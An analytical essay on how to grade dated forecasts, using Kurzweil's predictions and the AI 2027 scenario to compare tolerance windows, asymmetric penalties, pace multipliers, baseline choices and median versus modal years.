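Kurzweil counted 12 predictions that had not yet come true as "essentially correct". He argued that his book had made predictions by decade, not by year, and that even if he was a year or two out, he had been far closer than his critics, who had expected such things to take decades or never happen.

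The argument about decades would be convincing if Kurzweil had stated the tolerance in the book, but he explained it only once critics had started grading him. His chapters do jump from 2009 to 2019, so a reader could reasonably have taken "2009" to mean some time around then. He also gave himself credit for events that hadn't happened, so he was using one forecast to grade another. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis soon left this detail out, writing in an article Luu quotes that the 12 predictions "have turned out to be" essentially correct, "off by a year or two".

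The argument about critics is a good one when there is a rival forecast to compare. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. If a computer first passes in 2031, Kapor wins the bet. But if he had predicted 2060, he would have been wrong by 29 years and Kurzweil by only two, which would be good evidence that Kurzweil had understood the technology better. However, under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kapor's position is only that no computer will pass by 2029. He named no other date, so nobody can calculate his error, and choosing a date for him afterwards would be unfair.

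Even when both forecasters give dates, the comparison is very lenient. A forecaster who says 2029 is closer than one who says 2060 if the event happens before the middle of 2044, so the closer forecast can be 15 years off. Against someone who says "never", any date is closer if the event eventually happens. The comparison can show which of two people was less wrong, but Kurzweil used it to support a percentage of correct predictions, which requires his dates to be right.

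### When events come early

*What 2026 Looks Like* predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and an AI that could match human experts at the game Diplomacy for 2025. *Introducing AI 2027* lists both among the story's errors because both happened in late 2022. When Kokotajlo published the story in August 2021, he expected the restrictions in 35 months, and they came about 20 months early. He expected the Diplomacy AI in nearly four years, and it came about two and a half years early.

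A scenario describes what happens in each year, so a prediction that comes true early is still an error, even if its author seems to have been right and merely cautious. A Diplomacy AI in 2022 would be a hit if he had written "by 2025". The scenario's account of 2022 and 2023 was wrong about chip exports, and a Chinese company that had relied on it to decide when to stock up on chips would have done so too late.

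Graders also need to check that the early event is the one the author predicted. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, was "kind of cheating". He recalled that it played as well as people only if they didn't know they were facing an AI, and that its developers suspected opponents who knew would find ways to exploit it. If matching human experts requires beating people who know they are playing an AI, the prediction did not come true in 2022.

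### Should early and late cost the same?

Engineers who predict when machines will break down usually don't treat a failure that comes earlier than predicted the same as one that comes later. In NASA's 2008 *Prognostics Data Challenge*, teams estimated how many more cycles a machine would run before it failed. The penalty grew exponentially with the error, and it grew faster if the machine failed early. It was e^(*d*/10) − 1 for a failure *d* cycles earlier than predicted and e^(*d*/13) − 1 for one *d* cycles later. The penalty for an error of 50 cycles was therefore 147 points if the failure came early and 46 if it came late. PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) has the same kind of asymmetry.

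This makes sense for engines, because an unexpected failure costs much more than servicing a part too soon. The balance is different for other decisions, and *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics* (Owens, 2018) describes a standard way to work it out, which is to compare the cost of precautions with the loss from being caught unprepared. The cheaper the precautions are relative to that loss, the more false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing an event.

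No single asymmetric penalty suits every reader of an AI scenario, because some are hurt more when events come earlier than forecast and others when they come later. A government that needs two years to prepare its power grid for capable AI hackers suffers most if they appear before the forecast date, while a company that borrows heavily to build data centres for the demand forecast for 2027 suffers most if the demand comes in 2029.

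An asymmetric penalty also changes what forecasters write. Under the NASA formula, a team unsure when a machine will fail can expect a better score by naming a date somewhat earlier than its best guess. That bias is useful for scheduling maintenance, but scenario writers claim to give their best guess. It is better to penalise early and late errors equally, report the direction of each, and let readers decide which matters more.

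### Windows, sliding scales and separate grades

A grader who wants to allow some error in timing can set a tolerance window before checking any outcomes. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, mostly in government and UN reports. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters had given a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

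Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 236 had come true at some point, but only 152 had done so inside the window. The success rate was 36%, compared with 56% for a grader who ignored dates. Mullins also calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time under the same rule. Graders who use a window should always report this baseline, because more guesses succeed by luck when the window is wider.

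Mullins acknowledged that the 30% was subjective. Scaling the window to the forecast's length is easier to justify, because more can intervene in 20 years than in one. But it can also hide how much accuracy declines as forecasts get longer. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 37% for those of more than 20 years, partly because a 30-year forecast was allowed to be nine years out. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins worked on, did find that a forecast's length affected its accuracy.

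A fixed time window gives no credit for a near miss. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were judged "good and timely", which required them to occur before the century ended. An invention that arrived a month late was graded the same as one that never appeared. A sliding scale instead reduces credit gradually as the timing error grows. One simple version divides the error by the forecast's length and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum credit of 0.

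A grader can also report the event and the date separately. Mullins recorded whether each event had happened, whether it fell inside the window, and how many years early or late it was. Averaging these timing errors can mislead, because it leaves out events that haven't happened. Mullins concluded that forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, but this excludes 187 such events, and any of them that do happen will be late.

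To compare these methods, suppose two people predict that a law will take effect on 1 January 2026. One makes the prediction in January 2025, 12 months ahead, and the other in January 2021, 60 months ahead. The law takes effect on 1 September 2026, eight months later than both predicted.

| Method | 12-month forecast | 60-month forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | Miss | Miss |
| Window of 30% of the forecast's length | Miss (3.6 months allowed) | Hit (18 months allowed) |
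| Credit that falls with the error as a share of the forecast's length | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| NASA penalty, with months instead of cycles (0 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Separate grades | Happened, 8 months late (67% of the length) | Happened, 8 months late (13% of the length) |

The scaled methods are better for judging skill, because the person who wrote in 2025 had four more years of news to go on and should have come closer. But both forecasts equally misled anyone who prepared for 1 January 2026, so a method that ignores length is better for judging how useful the date was. Separate grades support either judgement but don't produce a single score.

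Scaled windows are awkward for the early chapters of a scenario. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so a 30% window would allow a claim about December 2027 almost ten months either way, but a claim about July 2025 less than one month. The chapter heading "Mid 2025" is already less precise than that. A grader could treat the heading as a range, as Mullins did, or set a minimum tolerance of a few months. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" in his earlier story, which suggests that a test requiring exact years would partly measure luck.

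### A storm at the wrong hour

Grading by strict dates can count one timing error as two mistakes. Suppose a forecast says a storm will hit at 3 p.m. and it arrives at 5 p.m. If a grader checks every hour, the forecast is wrong twice, once for a false alarm at three and once for a missed storm at five. A forecast of a dry afternoon is wrong only once. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, and it can make detailed weather forecasts seem worse than vague ones (Haiden and Lledó, 2023, *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*).

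Owens gives an example with the solar wind, the stream of particles from the sun. Over about four weeks in 2006 there were three bursts of fast wind. A computer model, which he had adjusted afterwards to make the illustration clearer, produced all three, but between 17 hours and just over two days early. It was wrong about 233 of the 655 hours, with 109 false alarms and 124 misses. A "forecast" that the wind would always blow at its average speed did better by this measure, with only 192 hours wrong, even though it never predicted a burst. According to *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, once a forecast puts an event in the wrong place, ordinary scores are also insensitive to how far off it is.

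Scenario graders can make the same mistake if they grade a story year by year. Kokotajlo would lose one point because his 2024 chapter predicts chip restrictions that had already happened, and another because his 2022 chapter leaves them out. An author who never mentioned chips would lose only one point. Graders who check only what a text predicts, as Spicer did, avoid the double penalty, but they never penalise omissions, so the author who ignored chips would lose nothing.

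Meteorologists deal with this by comparing neighbourhoods instead of single points. *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* (Ebert, 2009) explains that forecasters read a model's output loosely, as meaning "at about this time", because they may know from experience that its timing is usually right to within an hour or two. In one method it describes, an observed event counts as a hit if the forecast has such an event anywhere in a surrounding window of time and space. Widening the window makes hits easier to get but also produces more false alarms, because a forecast storm then counts as a false alarm at every nearby point that stays dry.

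Another method, the fractions skill score, compares how much of each window the event fills. Owens adapted it to time by calculating the share of hours with fast wind in each window, for both the forecast and the observations. He averaged the squared differences, divided the result by the same figure for the constant forecast, and subtracted that from 1. A positive score therefore means the model did better than the constant forecast. The model scored −0.21 with one-hour windows and 0.2 with 45-hour windows. With 630-hour windows, which covered nearly the whole period, most of the scores were close to 1, but they measured little more than whether the model had predicted the right total amount of fast wind.

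The most useful idea for grading scenarios is to report results for several time windows instead of choosing one. Kokotajlo's predictions about chip restrictions and Diplomacy both fail with a tolerance of one year. With two years the chip prediction passes, and with three years both do. A table like this for a whole scenario would show how accurate its dates were without requiring anyone to defend a particular cutoff. It would still be less reliable than a weather score. Storms recur, so forecasters can learn a model's usual timing error, but most events in a scenario happen for the first time.

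### When "not yet" becomes "no"

Any tolerance for mistimed predictions needs a final date. Otherwise forecasters can keep saying that the event is still on its way, a defence Tetlock's experts used, and many will eventually be right just because enough time has passed. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, someone with no special insight who predicts it for next year will be right 10% of the time. With a five-year deadline the figure is 41%, and with a 20-year deadline it is 88%.

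A tolerance window automatically sets a final date for a forecast. In the example of the law, the 12-month forecast would become a permanent miss in mid-April 2026 and the 60-month forecast in July 2027. On the sliding scale, credit falls to zero in January 2027 for the first and January 2031 for the second. If the law took effect later, a grader could still record that it had happened, but the forecast would earn no credit. A story that gives one date needs a window, but forecasters don't need one if they spread their probability over many dates.

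Anyone who still expects the event after the final date can make a new forecast with a new deadline, but the old miss stays in the record. When the billion-dollar training run hadn't happened by 2024, the State of AI Report's verdict was "Not quite yet — let's give it another year", but it did not include the prediction in its next list. If it had, and the run had happened by the new deadline, the record would now show one miss and one hit.

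## Can earliness and lateness be summed up as one pace of progress?

Grading every date separately produces a long list of errors. *AI 2027*, for example, expected a $500 billion company four months too soon and slightly underestimated revenue. The AI Futures Project reduces such a list to one number, the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as depicted. The group estimated *AI 2027*'s multiplier at about 0.65 in February 2026 and about 0.75 in August.

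### How to calculate a pace

Forecasters have to check that events are roughly following the scenario before they estimate a speed and shift the remaining dates. The AI Futures Project sets no threshold for this, so forecasters have to use their judgement.

A formula for the speed follows from the definition. The grader finds the point at which the story reached the value that a quantity has in reality, and compares the two times:

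pace = months the story took to reach the value ÷ months reality took to reach it

*AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the predicted score rose steadily, it would have reached 74.5% after 19% of the period, so the pace of progress was 0.19. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the grader would count doublings instead of points.

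Pace is simpler to calculate for dated milestones. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October, to reach that value. That is 0.33 times the predicted pace (two divided by six). Eli Lifland, who wrote the February grading, later gave the group's own figure for valuation as 44%, so the group must have calculated it differently. It may have compared end-of-year values instead of dates.

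The pace measured from valuations can also change suddenly. A few months after the grading, Lifland considered valuations about on trend, because investors were by then pricing the leading companies close to $1 trillion, the story's figure for April 2026. A private company's official value usually changes only when it raises money, so a single funding round can move a prediction from very late to on time.

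### One benchmark, four speeds

The measured pace of progress depends heavily on the baseline, the value a quantity is assumed to have had when the scenario began. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from October 2025, argued about the baseline for SWE-bench Verified. One commenter pointed out that the highest score on its public leaderboard was 65.4% when the scenario appeared. Anthropic had reported about 70% for a model that made many attempts at each problem and used a scoring program to choose among them. A newer model scored 82% with a similar method at the end of September.

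These figures give very different speeds for the same prediction. The last two rows of the table treat the deadline as the end of August, five months after publication.

| Baseline | Later score | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the group's figure | 74.5% by the deadline | 0.19 |
| 65.4%, the public leaderboard | 74.5% by the deadline | 0.46 |
| 72%, the group's figure | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | 0.38 |
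| About 70%, with many attempts | 82% at the end of September, with many attempts | 0.67 |

A grader should at least use the same procedure for the starting and final scores, as the last row does. Comparing a starting score from many attempts with a final score from one makes progress look slower than it was, and the reverse makes it look faster. The commenter who calculated the figure in the last row thought even that was generous, because scores with many attempts had risen by only 1.8 points over the previous four months.

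A grader can also get the arithmetic wrong by treating a percentage increase in time as the same percentage decrease in speed. The assessor estimated that reality had taken five months to do what the story did in four, and called this 25% slower. Taking 25% longer means the speed was 20% lower. For progress that was 33% slower, he then moved an event from 21 months into the story to 28 months. That is correct if everything takes a third longer, but the commenter had calculated that the speed was a third lower, which puts the event at 31.5 months, in November 2027 instead of August.

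Even an undisputed benchmark score would be an imperfect measure of the pace of progress. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the comparison with people is not quite equal. But METR concludes that forecasters should treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence and not as decisive.

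### Averaging the speeds

The AI Futures Project got its headline figure by averaging the paces of different categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave higher results, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes from the seven predictions about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven had averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%.

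The group gives computing power less weight because most of the group's uncertainty is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power. But weighting categories equally is also a choice, and it makes a category with one badly measured prediction count as much as a category with seven predictions.

The choice of average matters more once the group turns the pace into a date. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. January and December 2027 are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. Divided by 0.65, these become 32 and 49 months, or December 2027 and May 2029, which matches the group's "late-2027 to mid-2029". The same calculation with the other averages gives these dates:

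| Average used | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

People who agree about what happened in 2025 can therefore differ by 11 months on when the takeoff will start and by 17 months on when it will end, only because they average differently.

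The projected date also depends on which event the grader chooses when stretching the timeline. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication, and dividing that by 0.65 gives March 2028. This may be why Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that a 65% pace would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. He cited the pace as one of several reasons for moving his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another was that METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, had been growing faster than he and Lifland had assumed.

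The group did not fully trust its stretched dates because it expected growth in training computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow down. To account for this, it used its AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress. It first set the model to produce the stretched takeoff with no slowdown in either kind of growth, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware design, which would shorten the takeoff.

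### The August figure

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's speed, depending on the choice of metrics and average. Its projection used 75% and put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. The group has not published another grading since.

The figure was higher than February's, but the group had also changed what it graded. It removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the very slow SWE-bench result. It did not grade the computing budget of the story's Chinese company because it had too little data. It also split its estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into separate estimates for publicly available AI and AI used inside companies. One author later suggested leaving out the poll on public concern, because public concern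 does not make AI more capable. This would have raised the pace further.

Dropping expired predictions is sensible for estimating the current speed, because the SWE-bench result describes a few months in 2025 and doesn't show how things went in 2026. But the February and August figures then come from different sets of predictions, so the ten-point difference can't be read as an acceleration. To measure acceleration, a grader would have to recalculate the February figure with only the metrics that remained in August.

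Readers of the February grading gave their own estimates on the AI Futures Project's blog. One posted a March estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro of 70%, with a range of 60% to 80%. Another reader, who had assessed the scenario the previous November, said he would have guessed 75% to 80%. These estimates are close to the group's figures but add little support for them, because the model and the reader had both seen the 65% first.

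### Slower, or just later?

Stretching a story assumes that reality will keep falling further behind it. Reality could instead be late by a fixed number of months but moving at the predicted speed. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months in both the story and reality, but starts six months later in reality. After 24 months, it has doubled four times in the story and three times in reality. The real quantity is then at 50% of the predicted level, but it has covered 18 months of the story in 24 months, so its pace is 75%.

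| Months since the start | Share of predicted level | Pace | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 6 months |
| 24 | 50% | 75% | 6 months |
| 48 | 50% | 88% | 6 months |

The pace rises in every row, although nothing has sped up after the late start, because a single early delay lowers the pace a lot at first and less as time passes. Newspaper readers who saw "50%" one year and "75%" the next would probably conclude that progress was accelerating, even though the quantity had been doubling every six months all along.

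This may have happened to some extent with *AI 2027*. The February grading covered the nine months to the end of 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, events had reached a point just under six months into the story and were about three months late. By August, 16 months after publication, the pace was 75%, so events were 12 months into the story and four months late. The delay had grown slightly even though the pace had risen. If the delay had stayed at three months, the pace in August would have been about 80%. These calculations assume that the two gradings are comparable, which is only roughly true.

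The two assumptions lead to different forecasts. At a constant 75% of the predicted pace, the story's takeoff runs from August 2027 to October 2028 and lasts over 14 months. With a fixed delay of four months, it runs from May 2027 to April 2028 and lasts 11 months, as in the story. The constant ratio is the better assumption if growth rates are lower than predicted, while the fixed delay is better if a one-off event delayed progress or the story misjudged its starting point.

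### The dispute over AI's help with research

The lowest score in the February grading, for AI software R&D uplift, resulted from a wrong starting point. Uplift measures how many times faster AI companies' software research goes because of AI help. Lifland told Filan on the AXRP podcast that uplift in the story is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 1.9 by the end of the year. The group estimated that real uplift was growing at about 17% of the predicted pace.

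Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, took this as evidence that *AI 2027* was failing on what he considered its most important prediction, uplift, since the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. He thought the 65% mainly reflected things less directly related to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He described uplift as only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted.

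Kokotajlo replied that the group had been harsh on itself. When it wrote the story, it thought AI was already helping researchers more than it was. It had since lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of that year. He said AI's help to researchers was growing about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point.

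This can produce a tiny multiplier, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the story predicted that uplift would rise from 1.30 in April 2025 to 1.50 at the end of the year, and the group now thinks it rose from 1.13 to 1.33. Both gains are 0.20, so uplift grew as fast as predicted. But a grader who subtracts the story's baseline of 1.30 from 1.33 gets a gain of only 0.03 and reports a pace of 15%.

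Stretching the story by that figure would be badly misleading, because it implies that uplift will take 60 months from April 2025 to reach 1.50, instead of the story's nine. If uplift keeps rising at its real speed, it will reach 1.50 less than eight months late.

In his reply to Newman, Lifland also blamed the lowered baseline, but he wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, rather than uplift being 17% of the predicted level. Read literally, that is a multiplier of 0.83, which would not need special explanation. He was explaining why the number was so low, so he probably meant that the pace was 17% of the predicted one. He also said the calculation used the group's best guess for February 2026, while an author had told readers of the AI Futures Project's blog that the grading stopped exactly at the end of 2025.

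Newman added corrections to his post after the replies. He had treated a speed as a level, and the speed was low mainly because of the baseline. But his concern about uplift still holds. AI's contribution to its own development depends on the level of uplift, and research that goes 1.33 times as fast produces less progress than research that goes 1.5 times as fast, however steep the line is. The story overestimated how far this process had already gone at the story's start.

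An author wrote on the blog that the lowered estimate "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. The estimate was lowered mainly because of a METR trial published in July 2025, after the scenario, in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The grade is fair as a judgment of what readers were told in April 2025, since the starting value was part of the forecast and was too high. But it is much too harsh to use for projecting the rest of the story, and the group would do better to use the revised baseline for that and report the lower level separately.

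Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both baselines are educated guesses. After the METR trial, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff and found a median speed-up of two times for coding. This implies a smaller speed-up for research as a whole, because experiments also have to wait for computing power. A reader noted that individual reports in Anthropic's documentation ranged from 30% to 700%. Because the evidence varies so much, a precise figure like 17% mostly reflects the AI Futures Project's change of mind. The group kept the old baseline in August and acknowledged that the idea of a pace fits uplift less naturally than it fits the other metrics.

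The result also depends on the growth curve the grader assumes. In August the group proposed a simple model in which the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. In the invented example, that excess actually grew from 0.13 to 0.33, while in the story it grew from 0.30 to 0.50. Measured in doublings from the revised baseline, actual progress would have been 1.8 times as fast as the story's. A grader could therefore use the same four numbers to conclude that progress was far behind, on schedule or far ahead.

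### The graph with an error

The estimated pace of progress in coding time horizons depends on which predicted curve is used. The story's text doesn't give a time horizon for each date, so the AI Futures Project compared METR's measurements of time horizons at 80% reliability with two curves associated with its timelines model. Real progress was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It was at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the curve on a graph that the group had shared at the time, but that graph contained an error.

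Both figures rest on the same measurements, and a critic and a defender could each quote one of them accurately. The 0.66 figure is fairer for judging the group's public forecasts, because people saw the graph and could not have known that the model behind it gave a different result. The 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether the model's assumptions need changing. The group published both, which is better than choosing one, and added that its newer model would have given a figure between them if it had existed in April 2025.

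The choice of curve will matter even more for later gradings. In the original model's version of *AI 2027*, AIs complete tasks that take about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In a version that the group built by hand in its newer model, they complete tasks that take about a working year by then. The gap between roughly 120 hours and 2,000 is about four doublings. Kokotajlo's median estimate in April was that the time horizon doubles every four months, which would put the curves about 16 months of progress apart. An AI that could handle two months of work at the end of 2026 would be ahead of the original curve but behind the newer one. A reader of the February grading asked which curve the group was predicting, and a future grader will need the answer before calculating a pace.

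### One clock for everything

Even with settled baselines and curves, an average pace makes sense only if the different parts of the scenario move at a similar pace relative to the forecast. In the February grading they didn't. Uplift was at 17% of the predicted pace, valuation at 44%, and revenue at about 116%, judging by the 80% that Lifland gave as the average of valuation and revenue.

Averaging speeds also gives a misleading idea of when things will happen. Suppose one development moves at half the predicted speed and another at one and a half times the predicted speed. Their average pace is 1, which suggests that both are on schedule. But if both were predicted to take 12 months, one will take 24 months and the other eight, for an average of 16. If the next event in the scenario needs both, it can't happen until 24 months have passed.

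*AI 2027* has many events of this kind, because its takeoff requires both a lot of computing power and AIs that can do research. If computing power arrives on time but research ability arrives late, companies will have more computing power when AI automates coding than they had at that point in the story. The takeoff might then be faster than the one depicted, whereas stretching the story makes it slower. Kokotajlo seemed to expect something closer to the original speed. In February his median for the takeoff was about one year, although the group's stretched and adjusted version of the story took two.

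Small delays could also have larger effects if progress depends on reaching certain thresholds. *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this possibility about AI's help with research, but considered it unlikely to matter much in the early part of the story, where AI gives research only a modest boost. One commenter was less willing to extrapolate, arguing that inaccuracy in the early predictions didn't mean the later ones would all be slow by the same factor. The story's feedback loop also takes over only in 2027, so a pace measured before then may not apply afterwards.

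Rewriting the later chapters with the new information would be better than applying a multiplier, but it would take much more work. Lifland told AXRP that changing the computing figures in the story was fairly easy, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have been a great deal of work. A multiplier is reasonable as a rough check on other forecasts, which is how Kokotajlo used it in August. He noted that a 75% pace agreed well with the group's three other methods for predicting the Automated Coder, and he moved his forecast forward by only one month because of it.

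A grader can make the multiplier more informative by reporting the pace and the delay for each category, and by stretching the timeline only for events that depend on that category. Some events, such as elections with legally fixed dates, don't depend on the speed of AI at all.

The chapter on mid-2026 shows why this is difficult. In it, China's government brings the country's AI companies together and makes acquiring computing power a priority. In August the AI Futures Project found no sign of this and called the chapter "more of a miss". But at 75% of the story's speed, events from July 2026 are not due until about December. The prediction may simply be late if Chinese leaders are waiting for AI to become more capable, but it is wrong if they have decided on a different strategy. A grader has to look at China to find out which, because the two cases can't be distinguished by measuring benchmarks,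 revenue or computing power.

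## Should the story be scored, or the authors' stated probabilities?

The pace multiplier compares reality with the story, but the AI Futures Project's stated probabilities put the main milestones later than the story does. If superhuman coders arrive in 2030, the story will have been three years too early, while the median Lifland published at the same time will be right.

### How a good forecaster writes a story that fails

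Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The author should expect 16 of them to come true, but the chance that all 20 do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The story as a whole will therefore almost certainly be wrong. A grader who counts the claims that came true will probably find between 13 and 19 and conclude that the author's confidence was about right.

Claims in a scenario usually affect one another. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI develops broadly as the story describes. Each of the 20 claims has a 95% chance of coming true if it does, and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, and the expected number of hits is still 16. But the chance that the whole story comes true rises to 27%, and 16 hits would be unusual. The author will typically get about 19 if AI develops as described and about seven if it doesn't.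 Seven hits would look like 13 separate mistakes, though most of them would come from a single misjudgement about how AI would develop.

The calculation is harder still when each chapter assumes that the earlier ones have happened, as Kokotajlo's do. If the author of such a story is 80% sure of each step, that 80% assumes every earlier step is right. Multiplying the probabilities of the 20 steps then gives 1% for the whole story, however closely the claims are connected. The expected number of hits depends on what happens after the first miss. If one miss makes every later claim fail, the expected number is only about four.

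Readers, however, tend to find a story more likely when it contains more detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

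The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension, which could also happen without an invasion. But the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which was hard to imagine without one. Scenario writers supply reasons like this for nearly everything, so a reader of *AI 2027* may think the whole sequence is more likely than its authors did.

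Detail can also impress people who check a story afterwards. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had helped with the scenario's timelines found many of its predictions "scarily close" to events. He cited Anthropic's Pentagon contract and a model that had become a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Yet he moved his own median for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, and still thought the story's date of March 2027 unlikely. His caution seems right, because he had picked out the resemblances himself and admitted that he couldn't measure how many of the story's details were correct.

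### The most likely year and the middle year

A forecast for a date is usually a spread of probability over many years. Here is an invented one for some AI milestone:

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens in that year | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it has happened by the end of that year | 10% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

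The forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, the highest of any year, so 2027 is the mode. The median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. In forecasts of AI milestones, the median is often later than the mode, because an event that hasn't happened yet can come only a little earlier than expected but could come decades later.

A story should name the mode if graders will give credit only for the exact year, and the median if they will judge it by the size of the error. In the example, naming the median, 2028, gives an average error of 1.5 years, while naming the mode, 2027, gives 1.8.

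The AI Futures Project set its story in a modal year instead of a median one partly by accident. Lifland told Filan that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. That median was 2027 at the time and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because this was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had later medians, but according to Lifland, all of them saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely.

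In January 2026 Lifland compiled a table for the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that lists his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI over time. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft of the story) | 2027 | 2038 |
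| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At publication, Jurkovic's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of a group of FutureSearch forecasters was 2033.

During 2026 the authors moved back towards the story's date. They were by then forecasting the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts:

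| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts moved again less than three months later, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If a forecaster gives 2027 more than half of the probability, it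 is both their modal and median year.

The story could turn out more accurate than its authors' later probabilities. If AGI arrives in December 2027, the story's date will be right and Kokotajlo's January 2026 median will be three years too late. A grader would have to score both forecasts to show that he published a correct date and later gave a less accurate one.

### What the newspapers compared

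Newspapers reported the lengthening forecasts after the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected to this article and to others in the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror, complaining that some of them implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Four of them also compared the old modal year with a date the group had calculated by setting every input in the new model to its median. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

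The model's website showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default. Several articles attributed those results to Kokotajlo, although the site said whose inputs they were. The group later switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

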